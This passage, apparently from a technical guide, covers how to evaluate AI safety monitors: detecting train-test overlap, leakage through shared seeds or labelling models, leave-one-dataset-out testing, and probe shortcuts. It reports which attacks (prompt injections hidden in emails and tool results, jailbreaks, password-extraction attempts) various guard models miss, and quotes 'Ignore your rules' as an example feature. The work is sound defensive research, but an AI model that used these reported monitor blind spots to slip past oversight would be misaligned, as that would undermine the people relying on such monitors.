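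The table lists the kinds of overlap from the plainest to the least visible.

| What the two sets share | How to check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical texts | Compare hashes of the normalised texts | Any text with a changed word |
| Texts with mostly the same words | Look for shared word sequences | Paraphrases, translations and very short prompts |
| Texts with the same meaning | Compare embeddings against a similarity threshold | Pairs below the threshold |
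| Seed prompts | Trace where each dataset came from | Sources that nobody recorded |
| Authors or a text generator | Record who or what wrote each prompt | Habits that different authors or models have in common |
| A model that labelled or filtered the texts | Record the model, and have people label a sample | Harms that the filter has already removed |

### Identical texts

To find identical texts, a program normalises each text, for instance by converting it to lower case and collapsing extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text, and looks for hashes that occur in both the training and test sets.

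The *Baszta* team, which built the Polish safety classifier mentioned earlier, compared normalised texts in this way before testing on six public datasets. The team included the validation data used to set thresholds in the training pool.

| Test set | Texts | Found in the training pool | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded the test set |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded the test set |
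| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 | Removed the 149 texts |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Removed the 461 texts |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept all the texts |
| PolyGuardPrompts, Polish part | 1,725 | 0 | Kept all the texts |

The team had added PL-Guard's test files to the training pool as an ordinary source, and nobody noticed the overlap until the audit. PL-Guard's hand annotations and 200 safe examples had made it attractive for both training and testing.

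On PL-Guard, the classifier had an F1 of 0.997 for telling unsafe texts from safe ones, but on the four usable datasets its F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. Those datasets use different tasks, and some have doubtful labels, so the leak does not account for the whole difference. Still, the PL-Guard score is no evidence of how the classifier would do on new texts.

The team warns that exact matching can't show that two datasets are independent. About 38% of its validation data came from PolEval, a Polish collection that is also the source of KLEJ CBD. If PolEval contains two versions of a post that differ by one word, one could be in the training pool and the other among the 851 KLEJ CBD texts the team kept.

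### Near-duplicates

A common way to find near-duplicates is to look for word sequences that occur in both sets. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search for shared eight-word sequences and states that this search will not find paraphrased or translated test items.

Many safety prompts are too short for a search that looks for shared eight-word sequences. For example, "How do I forge a doctor's note?" and "How can I forge a doctor's note?" differ by one word, but each has only seven words, so the search cannot match them. Comparing hashes would miss them too, because the two prompts are not identical.

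A finer method cuts each text into overlapping pieces of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct pieces they share, divided by the number that occur in either. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses a fast approximation called MinHash and treats texts as near-duplicates if their similarity is about 0.8 or higher. Without capitals and question marks, the two prompts about the doctor's note share 20 of 33 pieces, so their similarity is 0.61. This check also misses them, because changing one word in a short prompt changes a large share of its pieces.

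Embeddings are better suited to such pairs because they reflect meaning more than exact wording. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used both kinds of check to choose datasets for an experiment. The first counted the prompts in each dataset that shared a 13-word sequence with another dataset of the same class (attacks or harmless texts). The second counted the prompts that had an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 to a prompt in another dataset of the same class. Narendra accepted only datasets in which each check flagged at most 5% of the prompts.

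AdvBench had little overlap by the word check, but about 15% of its prompts and about 10% of HarmBench's had a close paraphrase in another dataset, so Narendra excluded both. Three harmless datasets failed the word check instead, because their texts repeated the same templates.

Checks that compare wording did even worse on programming problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a language model's training data for problems that set the same task as a test item in different words. No single standard method for removing overlap detected more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

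Embedding similarity doesn't prove duplication either. In the same study, only 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. The best threshold also depends on the embedding model and the subject, so a builder should read some pairs at several similarity levels before choosing a threshold.

Even a well-chosen threshold can't show whether the overlap changes the result. To find out, a builder can remove the suspected duplicates from the training data, retrain the monitor and repeat the test. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, acknowledges this limit of its own similarity check, so it also reports results for a model trained on filtered data. That model did not do systematically worse.

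The checks will also pick out matched pairs. The builder should keep these but put both halves on the same side of the split.

Deleting the test items that match training items, as *Baszta* did with KLEJ CBD, may not remove all of the advantage that overlap gives a model. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. A related benchmark showed no such gain, although the model scored close to chance on it. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with monitors. Until someone does, it is safer to test on data from a source that contributed nothing to training than on the remaining items from a source that did.

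### Why a random split leaks

Duplicates within a single dataset are a problem whenever a builder splits it at random into training and test data. Golchin and Wetter, who studied the cue words in AdvBench and HarmBench, also compared each prompt in those datasets with every other prompt in the same dataset. They did the same with equally large samples of GSM8K, a collection of maths problems.

At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the dataset. Over 11% were still duplicates at 0.99, which makes them almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths sample. HarmBench was much less repetitive, but 16% of its prompts were duplicates at 0.85, over four times the 3.5% in its maths sample.

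Suppose a builder shuffles AdvBench and uses 80% of it for training. If a test prompt has one near-copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. If it has two, the chance that at least one is there rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Since 45% of AdvBench prompts have a near-identical partner, at least 0.45 × 0.80 = 36% of the test prompts should have one in the training set. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 89% of prompts have a partner, so the figure rises to at least 0.89 × 0.80 = 71%.

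*From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) measures how duplicates affect the related task of finding passwords and keys left in code. Duplicates in a popular dataset raised some detectors' scores by up to 26%.

The remedy is to group near-duplicates and assign each whole group to one side of the split. Goehausen and Sousa run their test with a random split and again with a grouped one, then use the difference in F1 to estimate the leakage. They keep the share of unsafe examples similar in every part of the split because an earlier version of their method didn't, so its estimate mixed the effects of leakage and class balance. If the program finds no near-duplicates, the two splits are equivalent and the comparison is uninformative.

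A loose similarity threshold can create very large groups. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common. When most of a dataset ends up in a single group, the builder can keep one prompt from each set of close copies, or use the whole dataset only for training or only for testing.

### Shared seeds, authors and generators

Two prompts may derive from the same original even when their wording no longer shows it. Many safety datasets borrow from older ones. Golchin and Wetter name StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench as key derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, so none of the four is a fully independent test for a monitor trained on the older two.

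A builder can use the published list of sources for *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) to calculate its direct overlap with a monitor's training data. The benchmark has 1,442 harmful queries for testing language models. These include all 520 AdvBench prompts, so 36% of the queries would already be in the training data of a monitor trained on AdvBench. SG-Bench also puts each query into six jailbreak formats, and randomly splitting those versions would often put the same query in both the training and test sets.

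To check for shared seeds, a builder reads each dataset's documentation, lists the datasets it drew on, and then does the same for those. Datasets that drew on the same source should go on the same side of the split unless the builder can remove the shared part. The builder should also label each prompt with its seed's identifier, so that rewrites, translations and jailbreak versions of a seed stay on the same side. Tracing fails when the documentation is incomplete, and it is often impossible for guard models that companies trained on private data.

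Prompts without a common seed may still come from the same authors or the same language model. If Shire and Kim had tested their hard negatives only on other prompts they wrote themselves, the false-alarm problem would have looked solved.

To check for overlap, the builder records who or what wrote each prompt and under which instructions, then tests the monitor on prompts from authors and generators that contributed nothing to training. Training a classifier to guess which set a text came from can reveal patterns in the writing that the records don't explain. But different language models may produce similar patterns, so switching to another generator does not guarantee an independent test.

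### The same model on both sides

A test can be circular if the monitor being tested helped select its texts, even if none of them appear in the monitor's training data. Mou and colleagues noticed that some queries in two of their sources, HarmfulQA and Beaver-eval, were not clearly harmful, so they kept only the queries that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, 244 from HarmfulQA and 428 from Beaver-eval. Those 672 queries make up 47% of the benchmark.

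Any harmful query that Llama Guard wrongly called safe is therefore missing from that part. Llama Guard would have 100% recall on it, and a monitor that misses similar queries would also score higher than it would on the full source. Suppose a source has 1,000 harmful queries and Llama Guard flags 800 of them, so only those 800 are kept. A new monitor catches the same 800 and 40 of the other 200. Its recall is 84% on the full source and 100% on the filtered one.

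Mou and colleagues compared Llama Guard's labels with human labels on a random sample and found 93.92% agreement. This suggests that the filter made few mistakes overall, but the harmful queries it missed are the most important ones to include in a test of monitors. The AdvBench and SALAD-Bench queries did not go through the filter, so harms that Llama Guard misses can still appear there. A safer procedure would have people review the queries that the filter rejects.

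Using the same models to label both training and test data causes a similar problem. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of images with user requests and model responses. Three existing guard models determined the labels for requests and responses in both the training data and the held-out test. The largest monitor trained on this data had an F1 of 95% on requests and 93% on responses in that test. On outside datasets with images, its average F1 was 81% on requests and 78% on responses.

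The outside datasets also differ in their images and policies, so it is unclear how much of the gap the shared labels explain. There is also evidence that the labels are imprecise. In a sample of 600 examples, they matched the human annotators' rating on a five-level scale only 52.5% of the time, although most of the rest were one level off. Wang and colleagues sensibly exclude their own test from the averages they use to compare monitors.

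### Public prompts and new ones

When a company does not publish a guard model's training data, outsiders can't check for overlap directly. They can compare the model's results on public prompts, which may be in the training data, with its results on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) made this comparison for ten guard models, using 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study.

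Qwen3Guard 8B had the largest drop in accuracy in the published comparison, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. The other models' accuracy fell by 6.5 to 45.6 points.

These figures mix harmless and harmful prompts in different proportions. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that lets almost everything through will score better on the public set for that reason alone. The published totals are enough to estimate recall on the harmful prompts.

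| | Qwen3Guard 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on public prompts | 91% | 51% |
| Accuracy on new prompts | 34% | 25% |
| Recall on harmful public prompts | 90–91% | 21–22% |
| Recall on harmful new prompts | 29–36% | 19–27% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large on harmful prompts alone. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its drop comes almost entirely from the different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets.

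Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's drop may reflect training on the public benchmarks, but accepts that the study can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the new prompts are harder, because Young wrote them to place requests in plausible professional settings, while many of the public prompts state the harm openly. Some of the labels may also be debatable. One published new prompt is a question about protection against social engineering, which many policies would allow.

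Results on the public prompts support the simpler explanation. Averaged over all the models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. Those collections were also available to anyone building a guard model, so publication alone evidently does not make prompts easy. Publication also does not prove that a model has trained on a dataset. Evertz and colleagues asked seven language models to complete texts from a public collection of code, and none reproduced any of them, although a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it.

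Greater difficulty therefore seems likely to explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop, though contamination may have added to it. A fairer test would use new prompts written to the same instructions as an existing benchmark, with the same harms, length and directness. If recall were much lower on the new prompts than on the benchmark, contamination would be the more likely cause.

### How a leak inflates recall

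Let *r* be a monitor's recall on unsafe examples it has not seen, *m* its recall on leaked ones, and *λ* the leaked share of the unsafe test examples. Then:

measured recall = (1 − *λ*) × *r* + *λ* × *m*

If the monitor has memorised every leaked example, *m* is 1 and the inflation is *λ* × (1 − *r*). The table shows the measured recall in that case.

| True recall | No leak | 10% leaked | 25% leaked | 50% leaked |
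|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% | 77.5% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 92.5% | 95% |

Leaked test examples raise the scores of weak monitors most. When half of the examples are leaked, the difference between the best and worst monitors in the table shrinks from 40 points to 20. If only one monitor has trained on the leaked examples, the ranking can reverse. A monitor with a true recall of 70% that has trained on 40% of the test examples scores 82%, ahead of a monitor that has trained on none of them and scores 80%.

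An experiment by Evertz and colleagues supports the straight-line relationship. They trained models to find security flaws in code and added growing shares of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

In practice, *m* can be below 1 because a monitor doesn't memorise everything. *m* can also be lower than *r* if the training copies carry the wrong label. Goehausen and Sousa look for prompts that appear in several datasets with conflicting labels and send them for relabelling.

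A builder who knows the leaked share, *λ*, can estimate the true recall. If the monitor has memorised all the leaked examples, its true miss rate is the measured miss rate divided by (1 − *λ*). For example, a monitor that misses 5% of the unsafe test examples, half of which had leaked, misses about 10% of new ones. Measuring recall directly on the clean examples is better if enough of them remain, but only one remained in the PL-Guard test.

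## Holding out whole datasets to test generalisation

A random split can be an easy test even after the builder has removed every duplicate. It puts texts from every source in both the training and test sets, so a monitor can score well just by telling the sources apart. This shortcut works best when each dataset is wholly harmful or wholly harmless, as with AdvBench and a collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

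In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets used the same password-guessing task, so Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six contain both. The published sizes imply that a program could label about 90% of the texts correctly just by recognising which dataset each came from and giving it that dataset's more common label.

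### Leaving one dataset out

A stricter test keeps the whole of a dataset out of training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) does this for each dataset in turn:

1. Collect *K* datasets, *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, and choose a measure such as accuracy.
2. Set one dataset, *D*ᵢ, aside.
3. Train a new monitor on all the other datasets, and use only those to choose its threshold and settings.
4. Test the monitor on *D*ᵢ.
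5. Return *D*ᵢ to the collection, set the next dataset aside and start again.

In symbols, where *f*₋ᵢ is the monitor trained on every dataset except *D*ᵢ:

LODOᵢ = Metric(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

This gives *K* scores, each from a different monitor. AUC requires both benign and malicious texts, so it can't be computed on 11 of the 17 datasets alone. One remedy is to compare each dataset's malicious texts with a single shared pool of benign ones, as David and Fomin did in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026).

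Holding out whole datasets comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how models trained on several kinds of data perform on a new kind. Fomin credits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) and the WILDS benchmark by Koh and colleagues (2021), and presents the application to malicious prompts as new.

Builders can also hold out a harm category or an attack type, but these tests measure something different.

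| Kept out of training | Still in training | What is new to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Similar harms from other sources, if there are any | Wording, format and labelling rules |
| One harm category, such as fraud | Other harms from the same sources | The subject |
| One attack type, such as role-play jailbreaks | Other attacks from the same sources | The technique |

TaskTracker, an earlier probe for prompt injection, was tested on held-out attack types, but its training and test texts came from the same datasets. Fomin points out that this does not test whether the probe generalises to a new dataset.

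### How far the scores fell

Fomin trained simple probes on the activations of four language models and compared leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing with five-fold cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles the texts, splits them into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Published gap (points) |
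|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be 16.9 points if the two AUCs are right. On Llama, the probe ranked a random malicious text below a random benign one 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, or 22 times as often.

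Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without training data from the same source.

| Dataset | Contents | Trained on the same source | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Prompt injections and safe prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and safe prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
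| Enron | Safe emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Prompt injections and safe prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Prompt injections and safe prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gap on deepset could easily be due to chance, since deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts. The two accuracy figures for each dataset also come from different samples of it.

HarmBench had the lowest score of all 17 datasets. When Fomin held it out, the Llama probe caught 42.8% of its requests, even though the training data included AdvBench, which also consists of direct harmful requests. When AdvBench was held out instead, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests. False positive rates on safe texts also varied widely. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the everyday instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails, so a company monitoring email would greatly underestimate its false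 positives if it relied on the probe's average rate of 6.8%.

A good score on one model is also weak evidence of a good score on another. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the results of an agent's tool calls. With that dataset held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The position at which the probe reads the activations matters too. Moving that position from the end of the user's message to the end of the whole formatted prompt raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered recall on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, from 71% to 29%.

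### Looking for dataset shortcuts

To check whether the activations reveal a text's source, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset. Using ordinary activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active for any one text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept.

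The classifier's success shows that a probe could use the source as a shortcut, but not that it does. Emails, tool calls and trivia questions differ so much that any good representation of text should separate them.

Fomin therefore also measured how much each feature's weight in the monitor depends on a particular dataset. Coefficient retention compares the weight *w*ⱼ of feature *j* in the monitor trained on everything with its weight when dataset *i* is missing, and takes the lowest ratio:

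*r*ⱼ = minimum over *i* of (*w*ⱼ without dataset *i* / *w*ⱼ with all datasets)

The invented example below has three datasets.

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your rules" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Email subject line | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05 |

The subject line seems to signal an attack only because dataset B contains malicious emails. Without B, the feature is almost useless.

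Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious texts as on benign ones, so they looked like sound evidence of an attack.

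Low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is spurious. After the merger, Mosscap is the only dataset devoted to password extraction. A feature that correctly detects such attempts would also lose much of its weight when Mosscap is held out, because it would help the probe classify few of the remaining examples. Six of the shortcuts depend on Mosscap, and the metric doesn't show which of them are actually spurious.

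When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcut features on Llama, the average AUC fell by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

### Seven fixes that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to improve the LODO results, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Attempted fix | Change in overall LODO accuracy (points) |
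|---|---|
| Train the monitor against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each text by 1 / (size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each text by 1 / √(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give safe and malicious texts equal weight within each dataset | 0.0 |
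| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was removing the directions that predict the dataset. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the dataset-predicting directions must have carried some information about harm as well as about the source. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, and a builder who saw only the average would miss both changes.

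The other failures are weaker evidence that the gap is hard to close. Four of the seven fixes only reweight the same texts, and none adds a new source. Fomin also did limited tuning, and the results of training against a second classifier varied from run to run.

Changing how the probe reads the model worked better. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to the user's message to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. They ran LODO on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious texts. On a 100-point scale, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where it was already high. On held-out HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUC rose from 80.9 to 91.1.

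The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign" did, although the meaningful labels gave better recall at a strict threshold on Llama and Gemma. The training datasets were the same throughout, so some of the probe's weakness on new datasets must come from how it reads the model.

### Detection by type of attack

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with three text-based monitors: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small detector of jailbreaks and injections; Llama Guard 3; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other monitor's false positive rate on the entirely benign datasets. The table gives the share of attacks that each monitor caught.

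| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and documents | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | Not tested | 24.3% | Not tested | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
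| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |
| *False positive rate* | *0.4%* | *0.4%* | *3.0%* | *3.0%* | *4.4%* | *4.4%* |

Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the direct harmful requests but only 15.2% of the extraction attempts. Meta built it to detect harmful conversations, and asking a chatbot for its secret password is not harmful in that sense. A developer who chose Llama Guard for its score on harmful requests would still need another safeguard to protect a system prompt or a password.

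The comparison depends heavily on the false positive rate. At 3.0%, the probe did better than Llama Guard on every attack that both could process except direct requests. At 0.4%, Prompt Guard did better than the probe on everything except direct requests. In a separate comparison, Deepset's injection detector flagged 82.4% of the benign texts. It also caught at least 96% of every type of attack, so it would appear to be the best monitor if false positive rates were left out.

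The rivals were not tested with LODO because they were already trained. They may have trained on some of these prompts, which would favour them over the probe. Some rows, including both tool results and password extraction, also use a single dataset, so a high score there may partly reflect that dataset's format.

### What causes the drop

Differences in difficulty can explain why HarmBench has a lower LODO score than AdvBench, but they don't explain well why accuracy on a single dataset drops when that dataset is held out of training. Mosscap's password attempts are about equally hard in both tests, yet accuracy fell by 20 points when the training data contained no other Mosscap examples.

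Such a drop could have several causes. The probe may have relied on Mosscap's format. It may also not have learned to detect password extraction, since holding out Mosscap removes nearly all the examples of that attack. Datasets also follow different labelling rules, and a monitor can learn a dataset's rules by training on part of it. LODO measures the combined effect of these causes.

Entirely malicious and entirely benign datasets do not fully explain the accuracy gap. Fomin calculated an average gap of 12.5 points across five of the six datasets that contain both malicious and benign text, excluding BIPIA, a set of hidden instructions that is 95% malicious. In those five, knowing which dataset a text came from doesn't determine its label, so the probe must have lost something else when the dataset was held out of training.

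Fixed thresholds exaggerate some of the accuracy gaps. Fomin flagged every text that scored above 0.5, but the best threshold for each dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On BIPIA, using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 17 points. HarmBench's 42.8% likewise understates how well the probe ranks texts. In the later experiment by David and Fomin, the Llama probe without an added instruction ranked a held-out HarmBench request above a benign text 81% of the time. The probe still isn't good enough to use, because at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign texts, it caught only 24% of the HarmBench requests.

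The pooled AUC may also exaggerate the gap, because LODO trains a separate monitor for each dataset and their scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one monitor gives a safe text 0.3 and an unsafe one 0.6, while another gives a safe text 0.7 and an unsafe one 0.9. Each monitor ranks its own texts perfectly, but in the pooled results the safe text at 0.7 outranks the unsafe one at 0.6. One of the four comparisons between safe and unsafe texts is therefore wrong, and the AUC is 0.75. Cross-validation is less affected because its five monitors train on nearly the same mix of data. David and Fomin warn about this problem and rely on differences between methods instead of absolute scores.

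Thresholds and offsets cannot explain the worst failures. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one safe and one harmful dataset. One of their probes on Gemma-3-27B flagged 21% of the safe prompts in Dolly but 16.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Lowering the threshold would help little, because the probe flagged safe prompts more often than harmful ones.

More varied training data seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained caught 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and wrongly flagged 14% of the benign prompts in Dolly. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets each time, caught 43% of HarmBench and flagged 0.4% of Dolly. The two experiments differ in other ways, and Fomin's result on Dolly may overstate how well the probe generalises. An audit of the 18 datasets found that 10.5% of the texts were exact duplicates across datasets,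 all of them benign, so when LODO holds out a benign dataset, copies of some of its prompts can remain in the training data.

### Transfer between BeaverTails and ToxicChat

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) removes differences in labelling policy as an explanation by labelling two datasets under the same policy. Bakker and Louizos took 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxicChat, had six language models reply to them, and used Llama Guard 3 to label every exchange as safe or unsafe. For each language model, they trained a probe on one dataset to predict these labels from the model's activations, and tested it on both. The table gives the average AUC, out of 100.

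| Trained on | Tested on BeaverTails | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 96.5 | 72.7 |
| ToxicChat | 83.9 | 88.6 |

Changing the training source lowered AUC by 12.6 points on BeaverTails and 15.9 on ToxicChat. A single guard model labelled all the data and AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so neither a change of labeller nor the choice of threshold explains the drop. The remaining difference is in the texts themselves, including the harms they cover and the way people write about them.

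Training on ToxicChat's logged prompts generalised better than training on BeaverTails's curated ones. This fits earlier evidence that detectors trained on other kinds of text do badly on real chatbot traffic, but two datasets are too few to establish a rule. Llama Guard also labelled both datasets, so a detector can score higher by repeating Llama Guard's mistakes.

Each of these probes was trained on only 600 prompts from one source. LODO keeps many sources in the training data, so it should usually be an easier test than transfer from one dataset to another.

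### Holding out a harm category

Fomin repeated the Llama experiment while holding out a whole attack category at a time. Removing AdvBench and HarmBench together lowered recall on them from 71% to 45%, so training on each had evidently helped the probe detect the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, accuracy fell by 1 point or less, except on LLMail, where it rose by 10 points. The probe had apparently learned something from the other two datasets of hidden instructions that did not apply to LLMail.

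*Prompt safety* datasets that label each prompt's topic allow a finer test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents a small monitor trained on WildGuardMix and reports how it performed when its developers removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data. The table gives the monitor's F1 on unsafe prompts about each topic.

| Topic | In training | Removed from training |
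|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

Scores for three topics barely changed, but the copyright score fell by 25 points. If the test for each topic contained only unsafe prompts, as the description suggests, precision was 100% by definition and copyright recall fell from about 77% to 45%. A request to reproduce a novel has little in common with the other harms in the dataset, unlike a request about violence.

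Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, saw the same spillover between harms. They trained a language model to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack. After training, it also began to flag conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation, though the question still mentioned only cyberattacks. They treat this as a failure to follow the prompt. When a builder tests a monitor on an unlisted harm, a good score may therefore come from related harms in the training data and may not carry over to something as different as copyright.

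The topic test is also limited because its training and test prompts both came from WildGuardMix, so the monitor had already been trained on prompts in the same style. To estimate how a monitor would handle a new harm from a new source, a builder should remove the harm from every training dataset and test on a dataset not used for training.

### Choosing what to hold out

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is too lenient when the held-out dataset is nearly the same as one still in training, so datasets that share seeds, authors or a text generator should be held out together. Overlap can also run mainly in one direction. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* compares the words in each test prompt with those in every training prompt from another dataset. About 10% of Aegis 2.0's test prompts had a nearly identical match in WildGuardMix's training data, but almost none of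 WildGuardMix's test prompts had a match in Aegis 2.0's training data. Holding out Aegis 2.0 while training on WildGuardMix would therefore be an easier test than the reverse.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is too harsh when the held-out dataset contains the only examples of an attack, because the finished monitor will have trained on them. The builder can look for a second source of that attack, or report the result as a test on an unknown attack. LODO is also too harsh if the dataset's labels follow a policy that conflicts with the deployment's, in which case the builder should relabel a sample before counting errors. The same is true if the dataset has a format that the service will never receive, and the builder should then leave it out of the average.

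The collection should include at least one held-out source that resembles the expected traffic, and both safe and unsafe texts from sources not used in training. Safe texts need particular care because a threshold set on one dataset can produce many more false positives on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of one jailbreak detector to flag 5% of safe prompts like those in Dolly. At the same threshold, it flagged between 12% and 27% of ToxicChat's safe prompts, depending on the language model. They recommend reporting recall for each family of attacks at a low false positive rate, measured on traffic like the deployment's. Separate figures matter because changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one family sometimes made it catch less of another.

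The number of datasets also limits how precise an average can be. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC on Llama, which is narrow because the pool contains many texts. But accuracy varied widely across the 17 datasets, averaging 80.6% with a standard deviation of 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 72% to 89%. The score on any single new dataset could fall far outside that range, so the report should list every dataset's result and highlight the lowest.

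Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires one training run per dataset. That takes minutes for a simple probe but may require too much compute for a large guard model. A builder with limited compute can instead hold out three or four groups of related datasets, chosen to differ in subject, format and origin.

Repeatedly using LODO scores to make design choices gradually weakens the test. For most of the models, Fomin chose which layer to read by comparing LODO scores, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high. A builder who uses LODO to compare layers, thresholds or training mixes should exclude one more dataset from all those comparisons and test on it once, after making the last choice.

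## Comparing the test with real deployment

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a monitor performs on texts from a new source. Deployment involves other changes, some of which affect a monitor's results even when the texts stay the same.

### Five ways deployment departs from a test

The table lists five changes and what a split into in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data can reveal about each.

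| What changes | Example | What an ID/OOD split can show |
|---|---|---|
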